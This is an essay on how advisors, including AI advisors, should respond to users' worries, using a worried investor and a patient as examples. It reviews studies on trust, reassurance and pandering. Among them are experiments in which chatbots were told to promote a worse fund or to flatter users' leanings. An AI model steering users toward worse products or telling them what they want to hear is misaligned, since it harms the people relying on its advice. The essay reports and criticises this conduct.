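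Honesty also limits how the advisor can answer. If the headline has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the advisor should say that it is very weak evidence, since calling it no evidence would be slightly false. The advisor should also avoid claiming feelings that it may not have. It can say "That is a frightening headline", but "I know how worrying this is" suggests that it has felt a similar worry.

When an advisor explains its reasoning, the user can also correct its mistakes more easily. Suppose the advisor dismisses the headline because it thinks the investor has 20 years to recover from a fall, but she now plans to use the money for a house deposit in the spring. She can point out the error if the advisor explains its reasoning, but they may both miss it if the advisor just says "keep the fund". The explanation matters more when the advisor is less reliable at identifying noise.

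### What human advisors do in volatile markets

Clients often call their financial advisors when prices fall. InvestmentNews' *Why uncertainty is making behavioral coaching more valuable than ever* (2026) recommends reminding them that a good plan already assumes markets will occasionally fall, then directing their attention to the risks that matter for their long-term goals. The article warns against dismissing clients' concerns outright and against staying silent, because silence leaves room for anxiety and speculation. It also suggests adapting the answer to the client. Some clients want a conversation, while others want a short written note that separates important developments from noise, and a client who has lived through a business failure may react to a falling market quite differently from one who hasn't.

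Some advisors now use AI to write these messages. *An AI Prompt to Calm Clients During Market Volatility* (Brown, 2026) recommends asking an AI to act as a certified financial planner and write an email to anxious clients who are considering emotional decisions. The email should acknowledge their concerns, provide context and reinforce their long-term focus.

Doctors in the UK have similar guidance from their regulator, the General Medical Council, which tells them to listen and respond to patients' concerns and preferences. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court described the doctor's advisory role as a dialogue, and said that a doctor doesn't fulfil it by bombarding a patient with technical information she can't be expected to grasp.

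These sources show what professionals consider good practice, which is weaker evidence than a trial of whether it helps. Many advisors also charge a percentage of the assets they manage, so telling clients to ignore the news and stay invested serves the advisors' commercial interest, though it may also be good advice. Acknowledging the worry, giving context and returning to goals is sound only if the advisor has first checked that the news is noise for this client.

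### Two model replies

A full reply to the investor could look like this.

> That's an unsettling headline to read when most of your savings are in one fund. There will be another crash at some point, and I can't tell you when. But headlines like this one appear before good years almost as often as before bad ones, so it is little help in predicting the year ahead. I would still keep the money in your current fund, because you have 20 years until you retire and any plan to hold shares for that long has to allow for several bad falls. I would reconsider if you expect to need some of this money in the next few years. It would also help to know what you did the last time the market fell. If you sold, or nearly did, a fund with fewer shares might suit you better, whatever the news is.

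The advisor gives context by saying how often such headlines precede bad years. It offers no theory about why a crash might or might not be coming, since such theories are often wrong. In the last paragraph, it treats her question as possible evidence about her, which it would miss if it only reassured her.

The patient asked directly about a scan, so his reply can begin with the answer.

> I wouldn't have the scan. The article describes tiredness as the first sign of this disease, so I can see why you wondered, but poor sleep, low iron, stress and many other common things also cause it. About 1 person in 100,000 has this disease. Being tired might raise your chance to 1 in 50,000, and at those odds a worrying scan result would almost certainly be a false alarm. I would have a blood pressure check this year instead. If you're still tired in a month, I'd see your doctor and mention the article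 if it's still on your mind. Is there a reason this disease caught your attention? If a relative has had it, or if you've noticed anything else, even something awkward to talk about, I'd like to know, because that could change my answer about the scan.

If the scan wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, it will produce about 500 false alarms among 50,000 people like him, only one of whom has the disease. Explaining this gives him a reason to avoid the scan for his own sake. Otherwise, he might suspect that the advisor is only trying to save someone money.

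Each reply is under 170 words and includes what would change the advice. A shorter version could drop the explanation for a user who just wants the conclusion but should keep the question about his circumstances, because only he can answer it.

### Is it paternalistic?

A critic might say that answering a concern without changing the advice is a polite way of managing people, because the advisor has already decided that the concern is irrelevant and acknowledges it to steer the user back to the plan. This objection is partly right about messages meant mainly to calm people down, since an AI told to reassure anxious clients will do so whether or not their anxiety is justified.

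But the court in *Montgomery* condemned a different kind of paternalism. The doctor kept quiet about a risk because she expected that her patient, if told, would make what the doctor considered the wrong choice. The court wanted doctors to treat patients as adults who can understand that treatment is uncertain and can live with the consequences of their choices. It did not ask doctors to hide their opinions. Once the patient knows the considerations for and against each option, a doctor should explain why she thinks one is medically better. The model replies similarly give a recommendation with reasons that the user can check and reject.

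The user must also be free to reject the advice. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent has to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. If the investor hears the explanation and still wants to sell, an AI with access to her account should tell her it disagrees and then carry out the sale. But as one of the judges in *Montgomery* noted, a patient can't force a doctor to provide treatment the doctor considers futile or inappropriate, although she is entitled to the information she needs to take part in the decision. An AI advisor can decline to recommend the scan, but it shouldn't pretend the scan is unavailable.

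Some people would rather not hear the explanation. *Montgomery* allows a patient to refuse information about risks, and in agency law an agent seeking the principal's consent need not disclose facts the principal has shown she doesn't want to know. If the investor asks for just a yes or no, giving her a paragraph on likelihood ratios would also be paternalistic.

A practical test of the advisor's sincerity is whether it would also tell a calm client in the same financial position that the headline is uninformative. If it would tell the calm client that there is some risk but the frightened one that there is none, it is managing the frightened client's mood.

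### When the user has many worries

Explanations take time, and some users have many worries. The court in *Montgomery* considered a similar objection, that doctors can't discuss every risk in a normal appointment. It replied that professional guidance had long required an approach broadly similar to its own, and that a legal duty was necessary so that even hurried doctors would stop to discuss the risks. An AI advisor has much less excuse than a doctor, because it can write another paragraph in a few seconds.

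But the user's time is still limited. Ten replies of 150 words each would take her about six minutes to read, and she could easily miss the recommendation among them. Steyvers and Mayer's model suggests that she may also stop paying attention to an advisor that comments on everything. And if the patient returns each day worried about a new disease, his anxiety may be the real problem, and talking about it would probably help him more than a tenth explanation of why he doesn't need a scan.

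The example of the ten treatments in *McCulloch* suggests a way to filter the user's worries. The advisor can give its recommendation first, then explain its view of the one or two worries most likely to make her act. It can give each of the others a line and offer to say more. If it can't tell which worry matters most to her, it can ask.

Before dismissing the headlines one at a time, though, the advisor should consider them together, because several slightly informative ones can add up to a reason to sell. The advisor could correctly tell the investor that each of eight headlines, taken alone, was no reason to sell, and still be wrong to advise her to hold.

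## The case for letting the concern change the advice

An investor who sells her fund in a crash gets little benefit from a plan that assumed she would hold it for 20 years. How good advice is therefore depends partly on whether the client keeps following it. If the investor's worry makes her likely to abandon the best plan on paper, a slightly worse plan that she will keep may serve her better. Doctors reason the same way when they prescribe a weaker drug that a patient will take every day instead of a stronger one whose side effects would make him stop.

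### A plan she will keep

Suppose Plan A is to leave all her savings in the stock-market fund, and Plan B is to move a quarter of them into bonds so that a crash would frighten her less.

| | Yearly return if she keeps to it | Yearly return if she abandons it | Chance that she abandons it | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5% | 2% | 40% | 3.8% |
| Plan B | 4.6% | 2% | 10% | 4.34% |

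Plan B is better by about half a point a year, even though the headline is still noise about the market. But the advisor could also try to persuade her to keep Plan A. If *p* is the chance that she abandons it after hearing the explanation, Plan A has an expected return of 5 − 3*p*, which is higher than Plan B's when *p* is below 22%. For Plan A to be the better choice, the explanation therefore has to cut the chance of abandonment nearly in half. The reduction may need to be larger, because the explanation could also help her keep to Plan B. If it cut Plan B's risk of abandonment from 10% to 5%, the threshold for Plan A would fall to about 18%.

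In the earlier panic-sale example, the advisor put the investor's chance of panicking at 10% before she mentioned the headline and at 31% afterwards. At 10%, Plan A has an expected return of 4.7%, more than Plan B returns even if she is certain to stick with it. At 31%, Plan A's expected return falls to about 4.1%, and Plan B is better.

The weak point is that the advisor has to guess these probabilities, and an advisor biased toward pleasing her can always guess a figure above 22%.

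### How trust helps anxious people take risks

Professional fund managers on average do worse than the market after fees, by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year for US mutual funds, yet investors keep hiring them. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) explains this by comparing financial advice to medicine. Many people know little about investing and are too nervous to take risks alone, so they pay someone they trust to help them.

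In their model, an investor puts a share *x* of her savings into a risky asset and the rest into a safe account. The risky asset is expected to return *R* more than the safe account, with variance σ, and the manager charges a fee *f* on the money he invests for her. Compared with leaving everything in the safe account, she gains:

x(R − f) − (a/2)x²σ

The first term is her expected extra return after the fee. The second is how much the risk reduces the investment's value to her, which depends on *a*, her anxiety about taking risk with this particular manager. Trust lowers *a*, which has much the same effect as making the investment less risky. Trust comes from familiarity, personal contact and advertising, not from past performance. When she invests alone, *a* is infinite, so she leaves everything in the bank.

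The share that suits her best is x = (R − f)/(aσ), which means that halving her anxiety doubles the amount she invests. Two managers compete for clients, but a client who trusts one of them more will pay extra to stay with him. The resulting fee is:

f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2

Here θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unevenly investors trust the two managers. If they trust both equally (θ = 0), competition drives the fee to zero. If θ = 1, each manager takes a quarter of *R*.

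Suppose *R* is 5 points, the fee is a quarter of that, or 1.25 points, the risky asset has a standard deviation of 20% (so the variance σ is 0.04), and *a* is 2. The investor puts 47% of her savings into the risky asset and earns about 1.8 points more on her total savings than the bank would pay. Without the fee, the same investments would have earned her 2.3 points more than the bank, so she underperforms the market by about half a point. After adjusting for risk, she is still better off by the equivalent of a guaranteed 0.9 points a year. Her manager has no special skill, but she gains because she would have taken no risk without him.

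The assumption that nobody invests alone is extreme, but Gennaioli and colleagues say their results need only that people take more risk with a manager than without one. They also concede that some of the trust may be an illusion, and argue that clients could benefit even then. A limit that matters more for the dispute over AI advisors is that the model doesn't let explanation change the investor's anxiety, so it can't show that accommodating her works better than explaining.

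### Why trusted managers pander

Gennaioli and colleagues then let clients hold mistaken beliefs. Their model now has two kinds of risky asset: a "hot" one that clients expect to do better, such as internet stocks in the late 1990s, and a "cold" one that will really do better. A client invests more in an asset the more she expects it to return, and the manager's fee on each dollar is a fixed fraction of that expected return. His profit on the asset therefore rises with the square of the return she expects. If she expects 6 extra points of return from an asset that will really yield 4 extra points, he earns 2.25 times as much on it as if she knew the truth. He could steer her to the right mix, but he would make less money.

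Reputation might discourage a manager from pandering to clients' mistaken beliefs, since buying the cold asset tends to bring better returns and attract more clients later. In the model, this works when clients trust both managers equally. Competition then cuts today's fees to zero, so a manager loses nothing by going against clients' beliefs, and the two managers never both pander. But the trust that helps clients take risks can also attach them so strongly to their managers that they would never leave. Both managers then pander if they care little enough about future profits, or if returns reveal little enough about skill.

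The model supports adapting a portfolio to a client's anxiety, which makes her better off, but not to a mistaken forecast, which makes her worse off and her manager richer. An AI company that charges a flat subscription doesn't earn higher fees when its users have inflated expectations, but it still has a reason to please them. Finding out whether human advisors pander in practice would require records of real advisory meetings.

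### Evidence from Canada

Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues (2018), in *Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking*, tested whether advisors lead people to take more risk. People who already want to buy shares may be more likely to hire an advisor, so comparing people with and without advisors isn't enough. They used a 2001 rule that made it more expensive to run an advisory business everywhere in Canada except Quebec. After the rule was announced, the share of households with an advisor fell by about 4 percentage points relative to Quebec, from a base of 40%.

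The paper estimates from this change that having an advisor makes a household 59 percentage points more likely to own any stocks or mutual funds and raises the risky share of its savings by 30 points. These estimates apply to households whose use of an advisor depended on the rule, and they are imprecise, with a standard error of 15.5 points on the 59-point figure.

Their second dataset, which covers more than 500,000 clients of three Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013, is more relevant to adherence. Clients who had to start with a new advisor before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, because theirs had retired, resigned or died, were 8 percentage points less likely to stay invested throughout it. In the invented example, cutting the chance of abandoning Plan A by 8 points, from 40% to 32%, would raise its expected return to 4.04%, but Plan B would still be better.

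Linnainmaa and colleagues treat the length of a relationship as a sign of trust, but they don't know whether long-serving advisors won that trust by changing their advice, by explaining it well or just by being familiar. They also don't find that human advice is clearly worth its price. If advice raises the share of a client's portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points, and stocks return 5 points more than safe assets, the client's expected return rises by 1.5 points a year, while the advice costs 2 to 3 points. An AI advisor could change that, since a subscription of $20 a month would cost someone with $100,000 in savings about a quarter of a point a year.

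Chatbots may also encourage people to invest. *The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, reports that in an experiment with 374 people, those who could consult a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. But they also looked more for confirmation of what they already thought, and that behaviour makes pandering profitable.

### How small a concession can be

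Softening a plan does less harm if a small concession is enough to keep the client from rejecting it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well high-school students had done on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own judgment or on a statistical model, and they knew the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

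A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People were much more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions even slightly. Many participants made the predictions worse, but the groups that could adjust them were more accurate overall because fewer people ignored the model altogether. Plan B involves the same trade, in which the advice may be less accurate but the user is more likely to follow it.

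People usually abandon a model later, after something has gone wrong. In a third experiment, participants made ten predictions, learned how large their errors had been and then chose a method for the next ten. Among those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. One reason may be that the second group had made no predictions of their own and so hadn't seen how poor their judgment was.

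If savers behave similarly, moving a tenth of the fund into bonds might reassure the investor as much as moving a quarter. Suppose this milder plan returns 4.9% and she still has only a 10% chance of abandoning it. Its expected return is then 4.61%, and explanation alone would have to cut the chance of abandoning Plan A to 13% to match it. It is a guess that savers would behave similarly, though, because predicting test scores is much less frightening than watching one's savings fall. The participants also made the adjustments themselves, so the results better support offering the investor a choice within limits than having an advisor soften its advice on her behalf.

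### What people say they want

In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) asked 817 people about a choice like the one between Plans A and B. An advice app could show the advice that would best achieve the user's goal, or less ambitious advice that more users would adopt. Most participants (80.5%) preferred the advice that was best for the goal. The questions covered investing, healthier living, route planning and training for a 5-kilometre run, and the preference was weaker for health. Participants who favoured the less ambitious advice often said that it would benefit more people, or that partly reaching a goal was worthwhile.

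This counts against softening advice by default. But people who prefer the ambitious plan may overestimate how likely they are to stick with it, and the investor who abandons Plan A probably didn't expect to when she chose it.

In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov compared four designs for advice on health and finance. Some put good outcomes first, and others prioritized the user's freedom to choose. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They wanted information and a recommendation from human experts, but preferred information alone from an AI. An AI that quietly replaced Plan A with Plan B would do what these participants liked least. Showing both plans with their likely results would suit them better.

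People's survey answers may not match their behavior. A blog post about the study, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov's point that many people keep using AI systems that make decisions for them. The investor also asked whether to keep her fund, which is a request for a recommendation.

### Preferences and beliefs

The adherence argument justifies adapting the advice to what the investor wants and can tolerate, but not telling her that her mistaken beliefs are true. Users often express preferences and mistaken beliefs together, so the advisor has to separate them.

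| What the user says | What it expresses | How the advisor can respond |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't sleep when my savings fall." | A preference for less risk | Offer a plan with more bonds |
| "The market will crash this year." | A belief the advisor thinks unfounded | Explain why the headline is weak evidence |
| "I'd rather find out why I'm tired now than wait a month." | A preference about timing | Suggest seeing the doctor this week |
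| "This rare disease would explain my tiredness." | A belief that is very probably false | Explain how rare it is and advise against the scan |

Some preferences depend on beliefs. The patient may want the reassurance of a scan only because he thinks he has a serious chance of having the disease. The advisor can test this by asking what he would want if he accepted its view of the facts. Once he learns how small his risk is, he may lose interest in the scan. But the investor may accept that the headline predicts nothing and still hate the thought of losing a third of her savings. She would then still want a safer plan, so the advisor should take that wish seriously.

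A harder case is an investor who hears the explanation, rejects it and will clearly sell when the next alarming story appears. Her belief is still mistaken, but the advisor may be right that she will act on it, so recommending Plan B for that reason is not catering. The portfolio would be the same if the advisor cited a coming crash instead of her likely reaction, so the stated reason matters a great deal.

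### Open and disguised compromises

In an open compromise, the advisor tells the client what it would otherwise recommend, what she would give up by choosing the softer plan, and why that plan might still suit her. For an investor who has said she sold everything in the last crash, it could look like this.

> I'd expect your current fund to do best if you held it for all 20 years. But you sold in the last crash, and doing that again could cost you much more than a cautious plan would. You could move a quarter of the fund into bonds. I'd expect this to lower your return by about 0.4 percentage points a year, or roughly $19,500 over 20 years on savings of $100,000. I'm not suggesting it because of the headline, which is very little help in predicting the year ahead. Would you pay that much for smaller falls, or would you rather stay as you are?

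An advisor who disguises the compromise recommends the same portfolio but gives a different reason, such as "With the market this dangerous, a quarter in bonds is the smarter investment." The investor doesn't know that the safer plan has a cost, so she can't weigh it. Some investors who heard the $19,500 figure would decide to sit through the crash. She also comes to believe that headlines are a good reason to sell shares. If she moves another quarter of her savings into bonds after each of the next three scares, at the same cost each time, her return falls to 3.4%, which is less than Plan A was worth with its 40% chance of abandonment.

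Some clients might not stick with a plan if they are told it is second best, which could be an argument for the disguise. In the example, though, the chance of the client abandoning Plan B could rise from 10% to 30% and the plan would still have a slightly higher expected return than Plan A.

### Using trust against the client

A more serious objection is that accommodating the investor may win trust that a company can later exploit. Once she finds her advisor reasonable about bonds, she may accept its suggestion of an expensive fund without checking the fees.

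*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) shows how far a chatbot can steer people towards a bad product. Participants decided how much of a fixed income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 100 units at a time, the second fund was better whatever the market did, because 97% of 94 is more than 91% of 98. For someone investing less than about 67, the first was always better. The researchers told a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random.

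| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. People who would probably have chosen well alone were also vulnerable to bad advice. Among participants who invested at least 67 units at a time, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. The professionals were a smaller, exploratory group, so their results are less certain.

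Most participants sent the chatbot only one message, and it had done nothing to accommodate them beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that a company can misuse an AI advisor's influence without first earning any trust, so refusing to soften advice would not remove the danger. It doesn't show that accommodation makes people easier to exploit.

The results cast more doubt on the idea that openness protects the client. Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, and they followed its advice just as readily. But they didn't know which fund paid the bank or how much, so the warning didn't help them compare the funds. In an open compromise, the advisor states the cost of the softer plan in points and dollars. That should be more useful than a general warning, though Greubel and colleagues didn't test it.

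User satisfaction is not much of a safeguard either. People rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms should not recommend a product that is always worse than an equivalent one unless they document something about the client that reverses the ranking. An AI advisor that softens its advice could similarly record the plan it would otherwise have recommended, the expected cost of the change and what the client said that justified it.

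## Does answering the concern win trust and improve decisions?

Explaining why the headline that worries her is noise could make the investor trust her advisor more, worry less or choose better, and any of these can happen without the others. She might find the explanation sensible and still worry. She might feel calmer and still sell the fund, or keep it on the advice of a chatbot that irritates her.

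A direct test would give many users with the same irrelevant worry the same recommendation and randomly vary whether the reply addressed the worry. The closest studies make other comparisons, such as advisors who agree versus advisors who disagree, a medical test versus no test, or an AI conversation versus no conversation, so none of them isolates the effect of addressing the worry.

### Trust

The investor won't know for years whether keeping her fund was the right choice, so she has to judge her advisor by something other than results. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) propose that people in this position use their own confident answers as a substitute for feedback. If the investor is sure of something, she would conclude that an advisor who disagrees is probably wrong, but she would hold the disagreement against the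 advisor much less if she were unsure.

In their first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which held more. They stated how confident they were, heard an advisor's recorded opinion and could then revise their answer. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Even without feedback, people could tell better advisors from worse ones, as long as the advisors' mistakes were unrelated to their own.

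The arithmetic shows why this works and where it fails. On a question with two possible answers, a user who is right with probability *a* and an independent advisor who is right with probability *b* agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Suppose the investor is sure of half her answers and gets 90% of those right, but guesses the rest and gets 50% right.

| Advisor | How often it is right | How often it agrees with her | How often it agrees when she is sure |
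|---|---|---|---|
| Good and independent | 90% | 66% | 82% |
| Mediocre and independent | 70% | 58% | 66% |
| Repeats her own answer | 70% | 100% | 100% |

If she looks only at the answers she is sure of, the gap between the good advisor and the mediocre one doubles, from 8 points to 16. But an advisor that repeats whatever she thinks scores higher than both, although it is no more accurate than she is. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made advisors' errors overlap with those of participants, whose trust became distorted in roughly this way when they got no feedback.

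An advisor that calls the investor's headline noise will probably lose some of her trust if she is certain that a crash is coming, even though the advisor is right, but it should lose little if she is only wondering about the headline. Counting dots is very different from managing savings, but both people in our examples have the same difficulty as the volunteers without feedback.

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found something similar with financial advice in *First Impressions Matter*. In their online experiment, participants chose between advisers who gave conflicting recommendations. Most participants could easily recognise good advice on some topics, but found it hard on others. Advisers whose early advice matched what participants expected won their trust, and tended to keep it even when their later advice on harder topics was bad.

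An AI advisor could earn trust honestly by first answering a question whose answer the user can check. But many users will start by asking about the headline, and a user who expects to be told to sell will get a different answer before the advisor has had a chance to show that it is reliable. Trying to win her trust at that point gives the advisor a reason to agree with her.

But more agreement does not always make an advisor more popular. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had people discuss decisions with one of two versions of a chatbot, without telling them how the versions differed. One was meant to behave like ordinary consumer products. The other had an extra instruction to help users feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. On a five-point scale, people rated the second version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and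 they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, so people may have had as much agreement as they wanted. Still, an advisor probably has little to gain from agreeing even more.

An AI can also lose trust by seeming not to have considered the user's particular case. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it, and about 27% when a computer would. Based on further experiments, the paper attributes this resistance to people's belief that AI treats everyone alike and would overlook what was unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised.

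An advisor that skipped the patient's question about the scan would confirm this suspicion. Mentioning his tiredness and asking why this disease caught his attention would give him some reason to think the advisor had considered him as an individual. However, Longoni and colleagues tested descriptions of medical services, not replies to worries. They also did so before ChatGPT existed, and the many people who now ask it about their health have evidently overcome any such resistance enough to ask.

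### Reassurance

The patient could trust his advisor completely and still worry. One response is to give him the scan, on the theory that a clear result will stop the worry. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) examined this theory by combining 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients. The trials compared testing with not testing people whose symptoms were unlikely to mean anything serious.

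Testing had no clear effect on patients' worry about illness, their general anxiety or how long their symptoms lasted. It may have slightly reduced later visits to the doctor, but that result appeared only after Rolfe and Burton excluded some trials that differed sharply from the rest. Few of the trials measured worry directly, so a modest benefit is still possible. But the evidence doesn't support promising patients that they can stop worrying once they've had a scan, and that reassurance is the main reason for recommending one to someone whose risk is 1 in 50,000.

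The trials compared tests with ordinary care, which might include a good explanation, a hurried one or none at all, so they don't show that explaining works better than testing. A patient who doubts a clear scan could also doubt an explanation of base rates.

An advisor can't reassure a user without knowing what the worry is. In *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007), patients listed their concerns before seeing a family doctor, and the researchers then checked which ones the visit had covered. After hearing the main complaint, some doctors asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to address, some asked about "anything else", and the rest followed their usual practice. Among patients with more than one concern, asking about "something else" cut unmet concerns by 78% compared to usual practice. Asking about "anything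 else" made no significant difference, probably because the wording suggests that the expected answer is no. Neither question made visits noticeably longer.

This matters most when the hidden concern is informative. Suppose the patient has a second symptom that embarrasses him, and that it occurs in half of people with the rare disease but only 1 in 200 people without it. If he mentions it, his chance of having the disease rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 500, and the scan becomes worth having. An advisor that had simply reassured him about his tiredness would have given him bad advice.

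But Heritage and colleagues measured whether concerns came up, and a patient can raise everything on his list and still go home just as anxious. We also don't know whether the wording works in a chat window. People may find it easier to type an embarrassing symptom than to say it, which would leave less for a carefully worded question to uncover.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more confident in their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot than after no conversation, both on problems with a correct answer and on matters of preference. This is the nearest thing to evidence that AI conversations reassure people. But most of the decisions involved a few dollars or were hypothetical, and someone can be confident that keeping a fund is right and still dread the next fall in its value.

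### Thirty kinds of decision

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly asked how a flattering advisor affects people's choices. Many researchers fear that it will make those choices more extreme. An investor inclined to sell would hear good reasons to sell and sell more, while one inclined to hold would become more stubborn. If so, engaging with a user's concern would be dangerous even when the advisor didn't intend to give in to it.

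The experiment took place in March 2026 with 1,510 US adults. Each of them made 10 decisions from a set of 30, which earlier researchers had assembled for another purpose. The set included dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, forecasting the US stock market, working out a tax bill, and giving money to a stranger. For each decision, participants:

1. read the problem and answered two questions to show they had understood it;
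2. said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a lot or a little;
3. talked to the ordinary chatbot, talked to the more sycophantic one or had no conversation, at random;
4. made their final choice.

The conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes. Participants could edit the suggested opening message, which described the problem and their leaning.

To compare such different decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers to the same problem vary. They then looked at the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

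| | No conversation | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. Both groups moved by roughly equal amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same as it would have been without any conversation, so greater sycophancy weakened the benefit of talking to an AI but didn't push people further apart.

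The gap narrowed even though 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems, so the result does not depend on a few unusual ones, although in many of the 25 the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The figure of 0.22 may be somewhat too high. Three of the problems offered only two options, and someone who has chosen an extreme can move only one way, so a conversation that merely confused people would also seem to bring them together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three problems with how certain people were about the better option, the effect fell to 0.13. But confusion can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made people less accurate.

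Investors need accuracy, and convergence is a poor substitute for it. If one investor wants to sell everything, another wants to sell nothing, and a conversation leads each to sell half, they have converged completely. But if holding was right, the conversation helped the first and harmed the second. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer, but nobody can say whether it improved their choices on questions of preference.

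The benefit seems to have come from what the chatbot told people. People with opposite leanings moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts, gave a larger share of arguments against the user's leaning or, where there was a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. Neither longer conversations nor more questions from the chatbot brought them closer together. This suggests that the useful part of a reply to the investor is the evidence of how little such headlines predict. Asking what she did in the last crash helps the advisor understand her, but it probably won't change her mind.

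Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and discount what it says accordingly, as they would a shop assistant's praise for a coat. Consistent with this, people who used AI tools at least once a week moved more than those who used them less. Someone new to chatbots who takes the agreement at face value may therefore benefit less from the conversation.

None of the 30 decisions was frightening. The closest to our investor's was a choice between a savings account and a share fund, but it involved no headline and no life savings. The closest to our patient's was about how much society should pay to cure a disease in 100 other people. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy might do more harm where people's identities are involved. The same could be true when people are afraid.

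### Does validation help the criticism go down?

Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that people accept unwelcome advice more readily after hearing something supportive, and found none. In conversations where the chatbot gave more arguments for the user's side, its facts and opposing arguments had no more effect than in other conversations. Many advisors believe that supportive comments do help, and if they were right, an AI advisor would have a practical reason to validate the investor's worry before telling her that the headline is noise.

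This is evidence against the claim that advisors must flatter users to be heard, but it is weaker than the main result because nobody randomly varied the number of supporting arguments while holding the criticism fixed. A chatbot may produce more supporting arguments for users who defend their position at length, and those users may be harder to persuade anyway, which would hide any benefit from the arguments.

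Users were randomly assigned to one of the two chatbots, but comparing them can't settle the question either. The more sycophantic chatbot also stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, so its users' choices might have moved less because of the sycophancy or because of the worse information.

The check also measured sugar by counting arguments for the user's side. Consider four ways to begin a reply to the investor:

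- "You clearly follow the markets closely."
- "You're right to be thinking about selling."
- "You've read that a crash is coming, so here is how much that headline can tell you."
- "Keep the money in your current fund."

The first sentence flatters her and the second validates her leaning. The third acknowledges what she raised without praising her or taking her side, and is how an advisor that engages with her concern would begin. The fourth ignores the headline. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are relevant to the first two. Their study didn't compare the third with the fourth, because both of its chatbots received messages that stated the user's leaning and neither had instructions to ignore it.

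So a neutral acknowledgement may or may not make the advice more persuasive. But it doesn't replace any facts, so it avoids the drawback that Conlon and Schwardmann found in the more sycophantic chatbot. An advisor can acknowledge the headline in one clause and spend the rest of the paragraph on the evidence.

### What investors did with real money

People who talk to an AI for three minutes in an experiment may behave differently with their own savings. Many investors already use AI. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Opinium in which 54% of 836 UK retail investors had used AI to look up investment information.

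*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) links what investors asked an AI assistant, and what it answered, to their later trades. Mezzi, an American wealth management platform, introduced the assistant in November 2024, basing it on ChatGPT and Gemini. Because investors started using it at different times, Baldinger could compare those who had just started with those who hadn't yet.

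Adopting the assistant raised investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points. Baldinger's thesis supervisor, Gupta, describes this in a summary, *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026), as a 23% increase over the earlier average, which implies that index funds rose from about 33% of new purchases to about 41%. The change appeared in the month people adopted the assistant and was still there nine months later.

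Holding a few individual stocks exposes an investor to risk that a diversified fund would avoid, without raising the expected return. Baldinger calculates the expected return investors give up this way and finds that adopting the assistant cut that loss by 0.43 percentage points a year, or $430 on savings of $100,000. Among the least diversified investors, the loss fell by 1.01 points.

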